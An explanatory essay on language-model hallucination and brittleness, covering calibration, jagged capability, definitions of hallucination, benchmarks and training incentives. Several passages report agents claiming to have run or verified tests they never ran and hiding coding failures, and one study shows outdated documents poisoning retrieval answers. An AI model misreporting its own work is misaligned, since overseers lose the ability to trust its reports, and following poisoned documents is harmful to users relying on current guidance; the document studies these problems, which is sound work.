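# Hallucination and brittleness in language models: whether failures at the limits of ability differ in kind

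## How a language model produces an answer, and what the question asks

A language model is a computer program that produces text by predicting it one small piece at a time. Language models run the chatbots ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini. They write software and help prove theorems, but they also make surprising mistakes. They state falsehoods as fact, which researchers call hallucination, and can get a question wrong after answering a differently worded version correctly, which researchers call brittleness. Some critics add that models have only a shallow understanding of what they write. People disagree about whether these failures are a separate kind of error or just the ordinary mistakes of an imperfect predictor. To settle this, we need to know something about how a model produces an answer and be clear about what "a separate kind" would mean.

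### From text to answer

Software first cuts the text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. *Language Model Behavior* (Chang and Bergen, 2024), a survey of more than 250 studies, gives the example "This is preposterous!", which might become six tokens: "this", "is", "prepo", "ster", "ous" and the exclamation mark. Each token has its own list of numbers. The model passes these lists through a stack of layers, which update each token's numbers using information from the tokens around it. The last layer produces the probability that each token in the model's vocabulary, usually 30,000 to 250,000 tokens, will come next.

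Suppose the text so far is "The capital of Australia is". A model might assign a probability of 80% to "Canberra", 15% to "Sydney" and the remaining 5% to everything else (the numbers are invented). A sampling method then picks the next token. Greedy sampling always takes the most probable token. Temperature sampling draws at random according to the probabilities, after a setting called the temperature has either concentrated them on the most probable tokens or made them more even. Top-k sampling draws only from the k most probable tokens, and nucleus sampling only from the top tokens whose probabilities add up to a chosen total. The chosen token joins the text, and the model computes a new distribution for the one after it.

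With these numbers, the same model produces "Sydney" about one time in seven under plain random drawing and never under greedy sampling. Once "Sydney" is in the text, every later token depends on it and no step in the loop checks whether the sentence is true, so the model may well go on to describe the parliament buildings of Sydney.

The probabilities come from training. In pretraining, developers have the model predict each next token in a very large body of text and adjust its internal numbers so that the token that actually came next gets a higher probability. They repeat this over billions or trillions of examples. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, an expert survey of the field, reports that this takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips. Nobody marks the sentences true or false, a point central to OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate*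 (2025). Large models rarely misspell because spelling follows patterns that recur constantly, but a pet's birthday follows no pattern that a model could learn.

A model fresh from pretraining continues text, so if someone types a question, it may respond with more questions. Developers turn it into an assistant through post-training, in which they train it further on chosen examples and use reinforcement learning to reward some outputs and penalise others. The reward can come from people's preferences between answers or from an automatic check, such as whether a sum is right or a program runs. The model's probabilities then reflect which outputs earned reward as well as how text usually continues.

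Many current models also write out intermediate steps, a "chain of thought", before they answer. The steps are themselves tokens, and the final answer depends on them as it depends on the question. They can have a large effect. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* gives a riddle about something dark in the morning that lives up high until it is ground and sits dry until it drowns. A model without reasoning answered "sugar cube" and explained line by line how a sugar cube fits (it is white, but looks dark in coffee). A reasoning model listed a pencil, coffee beans and a candle, wrote that pencils and candles have little to do with height or drowning, and answered "coffee bean", though its explanation was no tidier than the one for the sugar cube.

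Developers can connect a model to tools such as web search, a calculator or a program that runs code. The model writes a request, the surrounding software carries it out and adds the result to the text, and the model continues predicting. An agent is a model that works in this loop, planning and using tools over many steps. Tools change where an answer comes from, and so where it can go wrong. A model with web search can still fail to search, find an unreliable page or misreport an accurate one.

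### Three things called confidence

People say that a model is "confident" and mean at least three things by it.

A model's confidence may mean the probability it gives its own words. On a multiple-choice question, this is the largest of the probabilities for the letters A to D, after rescaling them to add up to one. Confidence is harder to measure for open answers because the probability of a whole answer is the product of the probabilities of its tokens. Ten tokens at 95% each make an answer at about 60%, so a longer answer scores lower just for being longer. A model can also split its probability between "Canberra" and "It is Canberra", which lowers the score of each even though both name the same city. *Internal, Verbalised, and Perceived Confidence in Multilingual LLMs* (Terranova, Birch and Ross, 2026) concludes that token probability in free-form answers measures the fluency of the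 text more than the likelihood of being right.

They may instead mean the confidence that a model states when asked, as a percentage or in a word like "probably". A statement such as "Confidence: 80%" is itself a sequence of tokens, as *ConfTuner* (2025) points out, and the model generates it the way it generates everything else, rather than reading it from an internal gauge. In tests on small models, *What Single-Prompt Accuracy Misses* (2026) found that average stated confidence was 25 to 60 percentage points higher than token probability on the same answers.

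Or they may mean tone. The sugar-cube answer sounded sure, though it gave no percentage. In *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know*, Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2024) report that users overestimate the accuracy of answers that come with a model's default explanations. Longer explanations raised users' confidence even when the extra length did not make the answers more accurate. When the experimenters changed the explanations to match the model's internal confidence, users were better at judging the answers' accuracy, so the model's internal confidence held useful information that the default explanations had not conveyed.

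Calibration is how well a model's confidence matches its success rate. If a model is well calibrated, about 70% of the answers it gives at 70% confidence are right. Suppose a model answers 100 questions. It states 90% confidence on 60 of them and gets 45 (75%) right, and it states 60% confidence on the other 40 and gets 26 (65%) right. It is overconfident by 15 points on the first group and underconfident by 5 on the second. The average size of these gaps, weighted by each group's share of the questions, is 0.6 × 15 + 0.4 × 5 = 11 points, which researchers call the expected calibration error. If overconfidence counts as positive and underconfidence as negative, the weighted average is 9 − 2 = 7 points of overconfidence, which ffrench-Constant, Huang and colleagues (2026) call the calibration gap in *ConfidenceBench*.

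Discrimination, the ability to give right answers higher confidence than wrong ones, is separate from calibration. The model above got 71 of 100 answers right. If it had assigned 71% confidence to every answer, it would have been perfectly calibrated, but its confidence would not have helped anyone tell the right answers from the wrong ones.

The best-calibrated measure of confidence depends on the test. Terranova and colleagues compared several measures in 23 open models, in seven languages. On multiple-choice questions, token probabilities were the best calibrated and stated percentages the worst. In free-form answers, confidence expressed in words was better calibrated than token probability, though both were poor, with calibration errors of 49 and 54 points respectively. Instruction tuning, the part of post-training that teaches a model to follow requests, made token probabilities less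 well calibrated and stated confidence better calibrated. Earlier studies also disagree, and *Same Answer, Different Confidence* (2026) shows that the best-calibrated measure can change with the measurement method even when the answers stay the same. A claim that "models are overconfident" is therefore of little use unless it specifies the measure of confidence and the kind of question.

Accuracy does not guarantee calibration either. ffrench-Constant and colleagues put 200 multiple-choice questions to 15 models and scored the percentages that the models stated. Five of them did worse than random guessing with an honest "25%" attached to every guess, several of these despite reasonable accuracy. (The study's better-known result, that the most accurate model was not the best calibrated, is thin: the two models concerned have the same score to three decimals.)

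Near the limit of a model's ability, its forecasts of success can be far too high. Khaitan, Ortega and colleagues (2026), in *Does a Frontier Large Language Model Know What It Can Solve?*, had ChatGPT 5.6 Sol Ultra list 100 open conjectures in geometric analysis, a branch of mathematics, each of which it gave itself at least a 50% chance of settling. After an audit, 87 remained. The model's average forecast for these was 61.7%, but it settled only nine, or 10.3%. The forecasts still had some predictive value. A solved problem had a higher forecast than an unsolved one about 71% of the time, and the 17 problems with forecasts of 75% or more included four of the nine successes. Some of the overconfidence probably comes from the design, because choosing problems that a model rates as solvable favors those it overrates, but this seems unlikely to explain the whole gap of 51 percentage points.

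### The capability boundary, and why it is jagged

The capability boundary is the region of tasks where a model's success falls from reliable to unreliable. One way to locate it is to plot success against difficulty. *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* does this for software tasks. METR, a research organisation that tests AI agents, times human experts on each task, runs the agent on it six times, and fits a curve that predicts the agent's chance of success from the human time. The agent's 50% time horizon is the task length at which the curve crosses 50%. The 80% horizon, defined the same way, is shorter.

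For GPT-5, a model from 2025, the 50% horizon was about 2 hours and 17 minutes. Yet among tasks that take an expert between 90 minutes and three hours, METR found that the agent succeeded every time on roughly a third, failed every time on another third, and had mixed results only on the rest. Newer models have horizons so long that METR now calls its own measurements above 16 hours unreliable, but how long a task takes a person is still only a loose guide to whether a model will succeed at it.

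Researchers call such a boundary jagged. The term comes from *Navigating the Jagged Technological Frontier*, a 2023 experiment with 758 management consultants, some of whom used GPT-4. On 18 tasks that suited the model, consultants who used it completed 12.2% more work and finished it 25.1% faster. The researchers also picked a business problem to lie beyond the model's ability. Of the consultants without AI, 84% solved it, compared with 71% of those with GPT-4 and 60% of those who had both GPT-4 and a short introduction to prompting. The consultants relied on the model where they should not have because tasks on the two sides of the boundary can look equally hard to the people doing them.

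Models much newer than GPT-4 still have jagged abilities, and can fail trivial tasks while succeeding at very hard ones. Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues (2026), in *Humanity's First Exam*, gave 18 recent models 544 simple prompts, without search or code. One task is to count the coffee mugs without steam rising from them at the front of a picture. Several models get this wrong, although models of this class contribute to research mathematics. The best model, GPT-6.2 Astra, answered correctly on 97.8% of single attempts. The researchers kept only prompts that at least one earlier model had failed, so these results are not failure rates for everyday use.

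"Hard" and "trivial" here mean hard and trivial for people. Ordering the same tasks by their difficulty for the model would remove the jaggedness by definition. Jaggedness is a mismatch between the human ordering and the model's, and it causes trouble because users can only go by the human one. *A Model of Artificial Jagged Intelligence* (2026) builds its theory on this point, arguing that a model can be very good on average and still be difficult to use if nobody can tell where it is good.

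### What would make a failure different in kind

The question whether failures at the limits of ability differ in kind contains three comparisons, and the answers need not match.

- **Failures at the capability boundary against errors well inside it.** "Well inside" has to mean tasks that the model nearly always gets right. Given a jagged boundary, a mug-counting puzzle may sit right at the edge.
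- **Hallucination against brittleness and shallow understanding.** An invented date, an answer that flips when someone renames the characters, and a misused concept that the model can define perfectly well might have one source or several.
- **Model failures against human ones.** People also misremember, slip and bluff, so a strange-looking error is not yet an inhuman one.

*Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) argues that hallucinations are not mysterious and "originate simply as errors in binary classification", that is, as failures to tell correct statements from incorrect ones. *Cognitive Dark Matter* (2026) argues that jagged intelligence is a problem of "failure type" as well as of task failure, and traces it to missing abilities such as metacognition, the monitoring of one's own thinking. Unlike a student who works harder after getting a D, a model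 may carry on as before even with feedback and tools. The two accounts are partly compatible, since the first explains how a false statement arises and the second explains why the model doesn't catch it. They disagree about whether a model's failures need any explanation beyond ordinary statistical error.

Four marks help test whether failures differ in kind: their cause, their observable signs, their response to remedies, and their pattern across tasks. For example, a car with an empty tank and a car with a flat battery both fail to start, but the failures differ on all four marks, so they differ in kind. With no fuel, the starter turns the engine briskly but the engine doesn't catch, while a flat battery gives a click and dim lights. Petrol fixes only the first car. An empty tank tends to follow a long drive, and a flat battery a night with the headlights on.

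A low battery that turns the engine sluggishly and starts it on the third try differs only in degree from a flat one that can't start it at all. Both lack charge, dim the lights, recover on a charger and get worse in the cold. Charge drains gradually, yet the car can start one morning and not the next, so a sudden change in outcome is weak evidence for a new kind of failure.

For language models, the remedy mark is often the easiest to test. Kelly and colleagues reduced the reasoning effort of one model, Gemini 4 Carbon, from high to low and measured how often it got all of 16 attempts right, four at each of four closely related prompts. That share fell by 42.4 percentage points on mathematical and rule-following tasks but by only 3.1 on visual tasks. The difference suggests that the two groups of failures have different causes, but does not prove it.

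The marks can also conflict. A corroded battery terminal causes the same click and dim lights as a flat battery, but charging the battery will not fix it. Similarly, a model asked for Australia's capital may write "Sydney" because random sampling happened to select it over a much more probable "Canberra", or because training made "Sydney" the most probable answer. The sentence and its confident tone are the same in both cases. Asking ten more times would tell the two causes apart, and a web search might well fix both errors. Whether to count them as the same kind of failure depends partly on the purpose. An engineer fixing the model will care most about causes and remedies, whereas a reader deciding whether to believe a single answer can see only the signs.

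## What counts as a hallucination, and how often it happens

Researchers agree that a model hallucinates when it names Sydney as the capital of Australia, but they agree on few other cases. *The System Hallucination Scale (SHS)* (Müller, Steiger and colleagues, 2026) cites a survey of fourteen bibliographic databases that found no consistent usage of the term. Published hallucination rates for OpenAI's GPT-5 family run from about 1% to more than 90%, depending on what the researchers asked and what they counted.

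### Unfaithful to a source, or false about the world

Researchers first worried about hallucination in systems that summarise or translate, where there is always a source text to compare with the output. A 2023 survey by Ji and colleagues, quoted in *Fakes of Varying Shades* (2024), therefore defined it as output that is "nonsensical or unfaithful to the provided source content". Suppose a doctor's note records that a patient feels sick but has not vomited. If a model summarising the note writes that the patient vomited, it contradicts the source, which researchers call an intrinsic hallucination. If it writes that the patient is a teacher, which the note doesn't mention, the hallucination is extrinsic. This is a hallucination even if the patient really is a teacher, because the model had no basis for writing it.

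A chatbot often has no source text in front of it, so researchers also compare its answers with the facts. A statement can pass one comparison and fail the other. The teacher detail is unfaithful to the note but may be true, while a summary can be false because it faithfully repeats a mistake in the note. Anthropic tests for both kinds of failure. *Honesty & Hallucinations*, a summary of the system card (safety document) published with Claude Mythos Preview, lists factual hallucinations and input hallucinations separately.

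Kees van Deemter's *The Pitfalls of Defining Hallucination* (2024) examined the classifications that researchers use for text generated from data and restated them in logical terms. On a logical reading, a summary contains no hallucination if everything in it follows from the source, and no omission if everything in the source follows from the summary. But what follows from the source depends on what else the reader may assume. If a note gives a patient's age as 54, it follows from the number alone that the patient is over 50. Concluding that the patient is old enough to vote requires some knowledge of voting laws, and whether the patient is middle-aged depends on where middle age starts. A strict annotator could mark the voting and middle-age statements as additions, though few doctors would call either a hallucination. A summary that leaves out a penicillin allergy adds nothing and contradicts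 nothing, yet it could do far more harm than one that invents a job for the patient.

Reiter (2025) also considers harm in *Defining hallucination is not straightforward*, objecting to a yes-or-no label for hallucination because some errors matter more than others. Wrongly recording that a patient was vomiting could lead to the wrong care, but making the same error about the patient's wife probably wouldn't.

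*A Unified Definition of Hallucination* (2025) proposes that anyone who uses the word should first specify what counts as the truth (the "reference world"), what the model could see, and which takes precedence if they conflict. For the doctor's note, the reference world could be the note itself or the patient's actual condition. Once a researcher has chosen, most of the disputes above have an answer, but that answer depends on the choice.

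### The strict definition: confident and wrong

Kim, Gal and colleagues (2026), in *What Hallucinations Have We Measured?*, argue for a narrower definition, in which a hallucination is a wrong answer given without any expression of doubt. "I'm not sure, but maybe Sydney" doesn't count, because the hedge gives readers a reason to check the answer, which a flat statement doesn't. The definition concerns tone, so a model could give "Sydney" a probability of only 15% and still hallucinate by stating it flatly.

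Of 91 papers with "hallucination" in the title at five major conferences between 2021 and 2025, only 35% defined it as a confident or plausible error. When Kim and colleagues surveyed 24 of the first authors, 23 said researchers should distinguish hallucination from expressed uncertainty, but only four said they had done so in their own work.

Kim and colleagues then divide hallucinations by asking each question again, using 30 paraphrases, several instructions and five sampling settings. If the model answers any version correctly, they call the error a "semantic illusion". The name comes from psychology, where people asked how many animals of each kind Moses took on the ark tend to answer "two", although they know that it was Noah. If the model never answers correctly and never expresses doubt, they call the error a confabulation. Using about ten paraphrases gives nearly the same labels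 as using all 30.

In a re-evaluation of 14 published methods on two models, the methods for correcting answers worked far better on semantic illusions than on confabulations. If errors are judged by what fixes them, this looks like a difference in kind, but part of the gap comes from how the errors were sorted. An error counts as a semantic illusion because a change of wording or settings can fix it, so it is unsurprising that methods that make such changes work.

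The formal rule also labels questions rather than individual answers, so the label may not fit the model's answer to the original question. If a model responds "I don't know" to the original question but gets one paraphrase right, the question counts as a semantic illusion, and so as a hallucination, although the model declined to answer it. If the model answers the original question with a flat falsehood, says "I don't know" to one paraphrase and never gets the answer right, the question counts as expressed uncertainty, although the original answer expressed none.

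### Errors, lies and confabulations

Some researchers define hallucinations by lack of support instead of by falsehood, because counting every confident wrong answer would include nearly every mistake a chatbot makes. It would then make little sense to ask whether hallucinations differ in kind from ordinary errors. *HalluHard* (Fan, Delsad and colleagues, 2026) defines a hallucination as a statement that neither the documents in the model's context nor its training supports. It excludes faulty reasoning, such as 1 + 1 = 3, and falsehoods that come from stale or skewed training data. *A Unified Definition of Hallucination* similarly limits hallucinations to errors that reflect a wrong picture of the reference world.

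On this view, a model that reads a train timetable correctly but subtracts the times wrongly has made an ordinary error, while one that invents a train has hallucinated. The distinction soon becomes unclear, because the wrong subtraction also produces a confident false statement about the journey time.

To lie is to say something you believe is false in order to deceive. To show that a model lied, a researcher would have to show that it represented the truth and that it produced the falsehood in order to mislead. If the model answers a paraphrase of the question correctly, that is some evidence that it had the truth available, but no evidence that it meant to mislead. People also give wrong answers without lying, as when someone who knows the ark was Noah's answers "two" when asked how many animals of each kind Moses took on it.

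"Confabulation" is a medical term for when patients fill gaps in memory with false accounts, without intending to deceive. Researchers on language models use it in two ways. Many mean an arbitrary invented answer that tends to change when someone asks again, such as a different birthday each time. Kim and colleagues mean an answer that stays wrong however one asks. A birthday that changes but is always wrong fits both uses. A popular myth that the model learned from its training data and repeats every time fits only the second. The more common sense is more useful for comparing causes because it separates filling a gap from repeating a learned mistake.

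### Four hard cases

The definitions give different verdicts on cases that are easy to imagine and, in two instances, common.

| Case | Unfaithful to a source? | False about the world? | Ungrounded? |
|---|---|---|---|
| A guessed birthday that happens to be right | No source to compare | No | Yes |
| Withdrawn medical advice taken from an outdated document | No | Yes | No |
| An invented court case in a story that the user requested | No source to compare | Yes | Yes, by request |
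| An agent's claim to have run tests that it never ran | Yes, to the record of its own actions | Yes | Yes |

Under a broad working definition, a hallucination is a plausible statement that a model presents as fact and that is false or has no support. The definition includes unsupported statements because a guess can happen to be true. A model that guesses a person's birthday has about a 1 in 365 chance of being right, and a test that checks only for truth will count a correct guess as knowledge, even though it has the same cause as a wrong one.

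The words "presents as fact" exclude fiction that the user requested. A story can still contain hallucinations by its own standards, for instance if the user makes the detective left-handed and the model later describes her as right-handed. Requested fiction can also become false claims when it is used as fact. A specimen legal brief, for example, may contain invented cases that are harmless in a specimen but become false claims when a lawyer files them.

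An agent that reports work it did not do is harder to classify. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) lists its test results for this behavior under deception, not hallucination. On coding tasks chosen to provoke dishonesty, the older GPT-5.6 Sol misrepresented its work about four times as often as GPT-6 Astra, for example by claiming to have completed or verified something when it had not. When a task needed a web search but the search tool was unavailable, Sol failed to mention this about ten times as often. Progress may not be steady. In *What GPT-6.2 Astra's hidden failures mean for you*, Owen (2026) relays a press report that OpenAI's tests found the newer GPT-6.2 Astra twice as likely to hide coding failures, but does not say what OpenAI compared it with.

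Whether a false report should be called "deception" depends on its cause. A model might write "all tests pass" because reports on finished code usually end that way, which would make the statement a hallucination about the model's own actions. It might also write this because training rewarded reports of success, even though the record of the failed tests was in its context. Counting false reports does not distinguish between these causes.

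### When the document is out of date

The definitions disagree most about answers based on outdated documents. In *Stale-Document Poisoning*, Ahmed, Galke Poech and Röttger (2026) measured how much damage such documents can do. Many systems look up documents before answering (retrieval-augmented generation), partly because their training data ages. The researchers collected 317 cases in which official sources had reversed themselves: 87 in medicine, 100 in law, 60 in software and 70 in the policies of online platforms. The US Supreme Court's 2024 decision to end four decades of judicial deference to federal agencies is this kind of reversal.

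They first asked a model each question without any document. If the model answered correctly, they asked again with a genuine but outdated document that supported the old answer. The poisoning rate is the share of these correct answers that became wrong.

Without an instruction to trust the document, the rate was 30% for a Llama model and 37% for a Qwen model. Explicitly telling the models to follow it raised the rates to 66% and 75%. With that instruction, rates across four open models ranged from 17% in software to 91% in medicine, and larger models did no better than small ones. GPT-5.5 answered at least 92% of the questions correctly without help, yet one outdated document overturned 74 of its 83 correct medical answers. When the researchers supplied a current document instead, models followed it in 97% to 100% of trials.

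To test whether the models could recognize an expired document, Ahmed and colleagues took 50 of the reversals, kept the document fixed and changed only the supposed date of the question. This made little difference. When the prompt stated when the old guidance stopped applying, however, the larger Qwen model switched to the new answer in all 50 cases and the larger Llama model in 47 or 50, depending on the format. The weak response to dates may be a less serious failure than it seems, because a document's age does not reveal whether anything has replaced it. But these models had mostly shown that they could give the newer answer, and they still abandoned it when shown the old document.

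These answers are false but grounded, so they count as hallucinations when checked against the world but not when checked against the document, which the model summarised faithfully. To a reader, they look the same as ungrounded false answers, but they need a different remedy. Looking things up usually helps with an ungrounded answer, whereas here it caused the error. A better remedy here is to choose documents more carefully. When Ahmed and colleagues ranked documents partly by how recent they were, poisoning fell by 4.6 to 10 percentage points, provided the dates were accurate.

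### Is it bullshit, or is everything a hallucination?

Some critics reject the word "hallucination". The best-known case against it is *ChatGPT is bullshit* (2024), by the philosophers Michael Townsen Hicks, James Humphries and Joe Slater. According to Müller and colleagues, the three argue that the model is indifferent to truth and does not misperceive anything.

Hicks, Humphries and Slater start from the philosopher Harry Frankfurt's account of bullshit. A liar keeps track of the truth in order to hide it, whereas a bullshitter doesn't care what the truth is. They call any speech or text produced without concern for truth "soft" bullshit, and reserve "hard" bullshit for speakers who also try to mislead their audience about their aims. One can object that indifference is an attitude, and that only something capable of caring can have it. A broken thermometer, for example, isn't indifferent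 to the temperature. Soft bullshit avoids this objection because it requires no attitude, but then a random number generator produces it too, which makes the comparison with a human bullshitter much weaker.

They then argue that language models fit the description because developers build them to produce text that resembles human writing, not to convey truths. This describes pretraining fairly well, but it is a weaker description of models whose post-training rewarded correct sums and working programs. A defender can reply that such a model pursues reward and still does not care about truth, like a student who learns the right answers only for the marks. That may be so, but the student's answers still track the truth wherever the marking does. The stale-document results give some support to both sides. The models dropped correct answers for whatever the document contained, which looks like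 indifference to truth, but the larger ones did not look indifferent when they recovered almost completely after being told in the prompt that the guidance had expired.

Hard bullshit requires an intention to mislead. Hicks, Humphries and Slater suggest that if a chatbot has anything like intentions, its function of sounding like someone trying to inform us might count as one. An objection is that this function comes from the developers. If the way a chatbot talks gives users a false idea of what it is doing, the people who designed it to talk that way are to blame, and the chatbot need not intend anything.

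Finally, they argue that "hallucination" misleads the public by suggesting that the model perceives the world and occasionally misperceives it. This is a fair complaint about the metaphor. Some evidence even suggests that users mind how answers are presented more than they mind the errors. Müller and colleagues had 193 people try to provoke hallucinations and then rate the answers on a scale from −1 to 1. Factual accuracy averaged 0.34, the reliability of sources 0.18 and freedom from deceptive presentation 0.09. These ratings are impressions, since nobody checked whether the answers were true. "Bullshit" is still a poor replacement, because on this argument a model's true statements are bullshit too, and people would need another word for the false ones.

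The claim that everything a model produces is a hallucination shows the same weakness more clearly. The computer scientist Andrej Karpathy, then at OpenAI, wrote in December 2023 that hallucinating is in a sense all that language models do, and that people use the word only when the result is false. The reasoning is that a model writes "Canberra" and "Sydney" by the same process, one that includes no check against the world, so the two outputs are the same kind of thing.

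A language model produces true and false statements through the same loop of prediction and sampling, but that loop can contain different processes, just as one brain can recall a friend's birthday and guess a stranger's. Experiments are needed to determine whether a model's internal activity differs between the two cases. A model with a search tool can also draw on outside sources, though unreliably. Even if the process were the same, users would still want to know which statements are true. If every output counted as a hallucination, the hallucination rate would be 100% for every model and couldn't help anyone choose or improve one.

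### Counting bluffs: AA-Omniscience

One of the most quoted hallucination rates comes from AA-Omniscience, a test by the benchmarking company Artificial Analysis. The original version had 6,000 questions on 42 topics in areas such as law, health and software engineering (Jackson, Keating and colleagues, *AA-Omniscience*, 2025). A revised version in October 2026 dropped questions that had become too easy.

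Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1* defines the hallucination rate as the number of wrong answers divided by the number of responses that were not correct, whether wrong, partly right or declined. The rate measures how often a model gives a wrong answer when it doesn't have the right one, not the share of all questions it gets wrong.

GPT-5.5 shows the difference. In April 2026 it had the highest accuracy of any model on the test, 57%, and a hallucination rate of 86%. Out of every 100 questions, it answered 57 correctly, answered 37 wrongly (86% of the other 43), and declined or partly answered the remaining six. So only 37% of all its responses were false. The website Live in the Future divided 86 by 57 and reported that the model produces 1.51 confident falsehoods for every correct answer. The correct figure is 37 divided by 57, or about 0.65.

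In early December 2026, Google's Gemini 4 Carbon had the lowest rate of any model, at 4%. Voss (2026), in *Gemini 4 Carbon Hits 4.2% Hallucination Rate*, puts the figure at 4.2% and adds that it is the lowest for any model that answers at least 45% of the questions correctly. The model therefore fails on at most 55 questions in 100. It gives a false answer to about two of the 100, and declines or only partly answers the rest of those it fails.

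Claude Fable 5.2, at its highest setting, leads on accuracy with 79%. It also leads with 67 on Artificial Analysis's net score, which works out as the percentage right minus the percentage wrong. Together, these figures imply that about 12 responses in 100 are wrong and nine are partly right or decline to answer. Its hallucination rate, the share of wrong answers among responses that aren't fully right, is therefore above 50%.

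Which model is better depends on how much harm a mistake would do. The net score gives one point for a right answer and deducts one for a wrong answer. If it deducted ten instead, Fable would score about −41 and Gemini 4 Carbon at least 22. A student quizzing themselves for fun might prefer Fable, and a pharmacist should probably prefer Gemini.

A low rate can also mean that a model rarely answers. In June 2026, Artificial Analysis listed the lowest rate as 1%, for MiniCPM5-1B, a tiny model. A program that answered "I don't know" to every question would score 0%. Still, the leading models have improved by more than declining to answer could explain. When the test came out in November 2025, Artificial Analysis reported that the best model scored only slightly above zero on the net measure. A model can raise its net score by declining questions it would have answered wrongly, but never above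 its percentage of correct answers. Fable's net score of 67 is higher than the best accuracy of April 2026, 57%, and comes from a harder set of questions.

### Counting unsupported claims: HalluHard

AA-Omniscience tests short answers from memory. Fan and colleagues built HalluHard to resemble longer conversations, in which a model writes several paragraphs and cites sources. It has 950 opening questions, with 250 each on legal cases, research papers and medical guidelines, and 200 on programming. A second model plays the user and asks two follow-up questions. Outside programming, an automatic judge picks out factual claims, looks up the cited sources and reads them in full where it can. A claim counts as a hallucination if its source doesn't exist or doesn't support it. For programming, the judge assesses each response as a whole and fails it if it contains even one invented package or function.

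These are the percentages for two leading models of late 2025, with and without web search.

| Questions | GPT-5.2 (thinking), no search | GPT-5.2 (thinking), web search | Claude Opus 4.5, no search | Claude Opus 4.5, web search |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Legal | 33.5 | 35.6 | 44.8 | 33.0 |
| Research | 75.3 | 52.6 | 84.0 | 29.6 |
| Medical | 74.0 | 48.8 | 85.6 | 29.2 |
| Programming | 32.2 | 15.8 | 25.7 | 29.0 |
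| Average | 53.8 | 38.2 | 60.0 | 30.2 |

Web search helped a great deal on research and medical questions, but GPT-5.2 did slightly worse with search on legal questions, and so did Opus 4.5 on programming questions.

Search also reduced faulty references proportionally far more than unsupported claims. On research questions, it cut the share of GPT-5.2's claims with a faulty reference from 28.1% to 6.4%, and the share without support in the source from 73.8% to 51.6%. With search, the model mostly stopped citing papers that don't exist, but it still attributed to real papers things that are not in them. Fan and colleagues suggest that this is because titles recur across the web, while details appear only in the full text, often in PDF files that the models could not open. Invented content is also harder for a reader to catch than an invented paper, because a quick search for the title will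 seem to confirm the citation.

The high figures need some care. Fan and colleagues define a hallucination as a claim that neither training nor documents support, but they measure whether the cited source supports the claim. A true statement that the model learned correctly but attributed to the wrong paper therefore counts as a hallucination. The judge also makes mistakes. In a check on more than 120 claims, it agreed with the human consensus on 87.9% of decisions about content, while two human annotators agreed with each other on 92.5%. The questions are also deliberately hard. Fan and colleagues note that GPT-5 models had reached a hallucination rate of about 1% on LongFact, an older test of long answers about well-documented topics, compared with 91.1% for GPT-5 on HalluHard's research questions.

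They also ran a smaller test of 350 short questions about artworks and papers, some invented and others real but obscure. Models were more likely to decline questions about the invented items and to hallucinate about the obscure ones. Perhaps a name is easier to recognise as unknown when it never appears in the training data than when it appears rarely. If so, hallucination is worst where a model has a little knowledge rather than none, which is roughly what one would expect at a capability boundary.

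### Developers' figures and court filings

Developers also publish their own hallucination rates. For GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI used conversations in which ChatGPT users had flagged a factual error by an earlier model. It measured how often Astra made any factual error and how often it repeated the flagged one. Astra made both kinds of error less often than GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI warns that the rates are much higher than in ordinary use because the conversations were ones where earlier models had made errors. This selection also slightly biases comparisons against those earlier models.

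Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI quietly boosts some of Astra's evaluation metrics*, compared archived copies of the September 2026 launch announcement and found that Astra's hallucination rate went from 4.2% to 2% and back, while Sol's went from 12.2% to 9.4% and back. OpenAI attributed such changes to differences between test runs and to corrections. Two Stanford researchers, Anka Reuel and Mike Hardy, told Forlini that the system card gives barely any details about the test, not even the number of questions. Gemini 4 Carbon's rate on AA-Omniscience is also 4.2%, but the two figures aren't comparable because Astra's is a share of flagged conversations and Carbon's is a share of the quiz questions it failed to get right.

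Outside the laboratory, the clearest record of hallucination comes from the courts. Voss reports that by June 2026 a public tracker had identified 1,598 US court cases involving citations that AI had invented, up from roughly 200 a year earlier. In one, the court fined two attorneys more than $110,000 for briefs with 15 nonexistent cases and eight fabricated quotations. The total has risen even though newer models invent fewer references, because the tracker counts incidents, not the share of AI-assisted filings that contain them. Its total also grows when more lawyers use AI and when more judges and opponents look up the citations. In each case, a person also filed the invented citation without checking it.

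## Why training produces confident false statements

Developers train a model first to predict text and then to give answers that earn reward. Both stages can produce confident false statements, such as invented court cases, as an unintended by-product. The fullest account of how this happens is *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2026), a version of their 2025 preprint revised for the journal *Nature*.

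A language model may repeat a myth from its training text. But Kalai and colleagues prove that even if every sentence in the training data is true, a model should still produce falsehoods after pretraining.

### Judging statements and producing them

The argument links producing a statement, as a chatbot does, to judging whether a given statement is valid. Judging validity is a yes-or-no classification problem, a kind that statisticians have studied for decades. In the judging test, half of the statements are true and are drawn in proportion to how often they occur in the training data. The other half are false and are drawn with equal probability from all the plausible falsehoods.

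Any language model can take this test, because it assigns a probability to every statement. If the probability is above a cut-off, count the statement as judged valid, and otherwise as judged false. The cut-off is one divided by the number of plausible falsehoods. Kalai and colleagues prove that:

error rate in producing ≥ 2 × error rate in judging − V/E − δ

Here V is the number of valid statements, E is the number of plausible false ones, and δ (delta) measures a kind of miscalibration.

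Suppose a model has learned nothing about a person and must guess their birthday, without the option of answering "I don't know". One date is valid and 364 are false. The model gives each date a probability of 1/365, just below the cut-off of 1/364, so it classifies every date as false. This is correct for the false half of the test and wrong for the true half, an error rate of 50%. V/E is about 0.3% and δ is zero, so the model must produce a wrong date at least 2 × 50% − 0.3% − 0 = 99.7% of the time. Random guessing meets this bound because it is wrong 364 times in 365, or about 99.7% of the time.

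The factor of two arises because each falsehood makes up 1/(2E) of the test, while a falsehood that the model misjudges as valid has a probability above 1/E. Each misjudged falsehood therefore adds at least twice as much to the errors in producing as to the errors in judging. True statements below the cut-off matter too. If they make up 10% of the training text, a calibrated model places about 10% of its output below the cut-off, where nearly everything is false.

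The term V/E accounts for questions with many valid answers. If someone asks for any true sentence about Paris, the model is unlikely to get it wrong, and the term cancels much of the bound.

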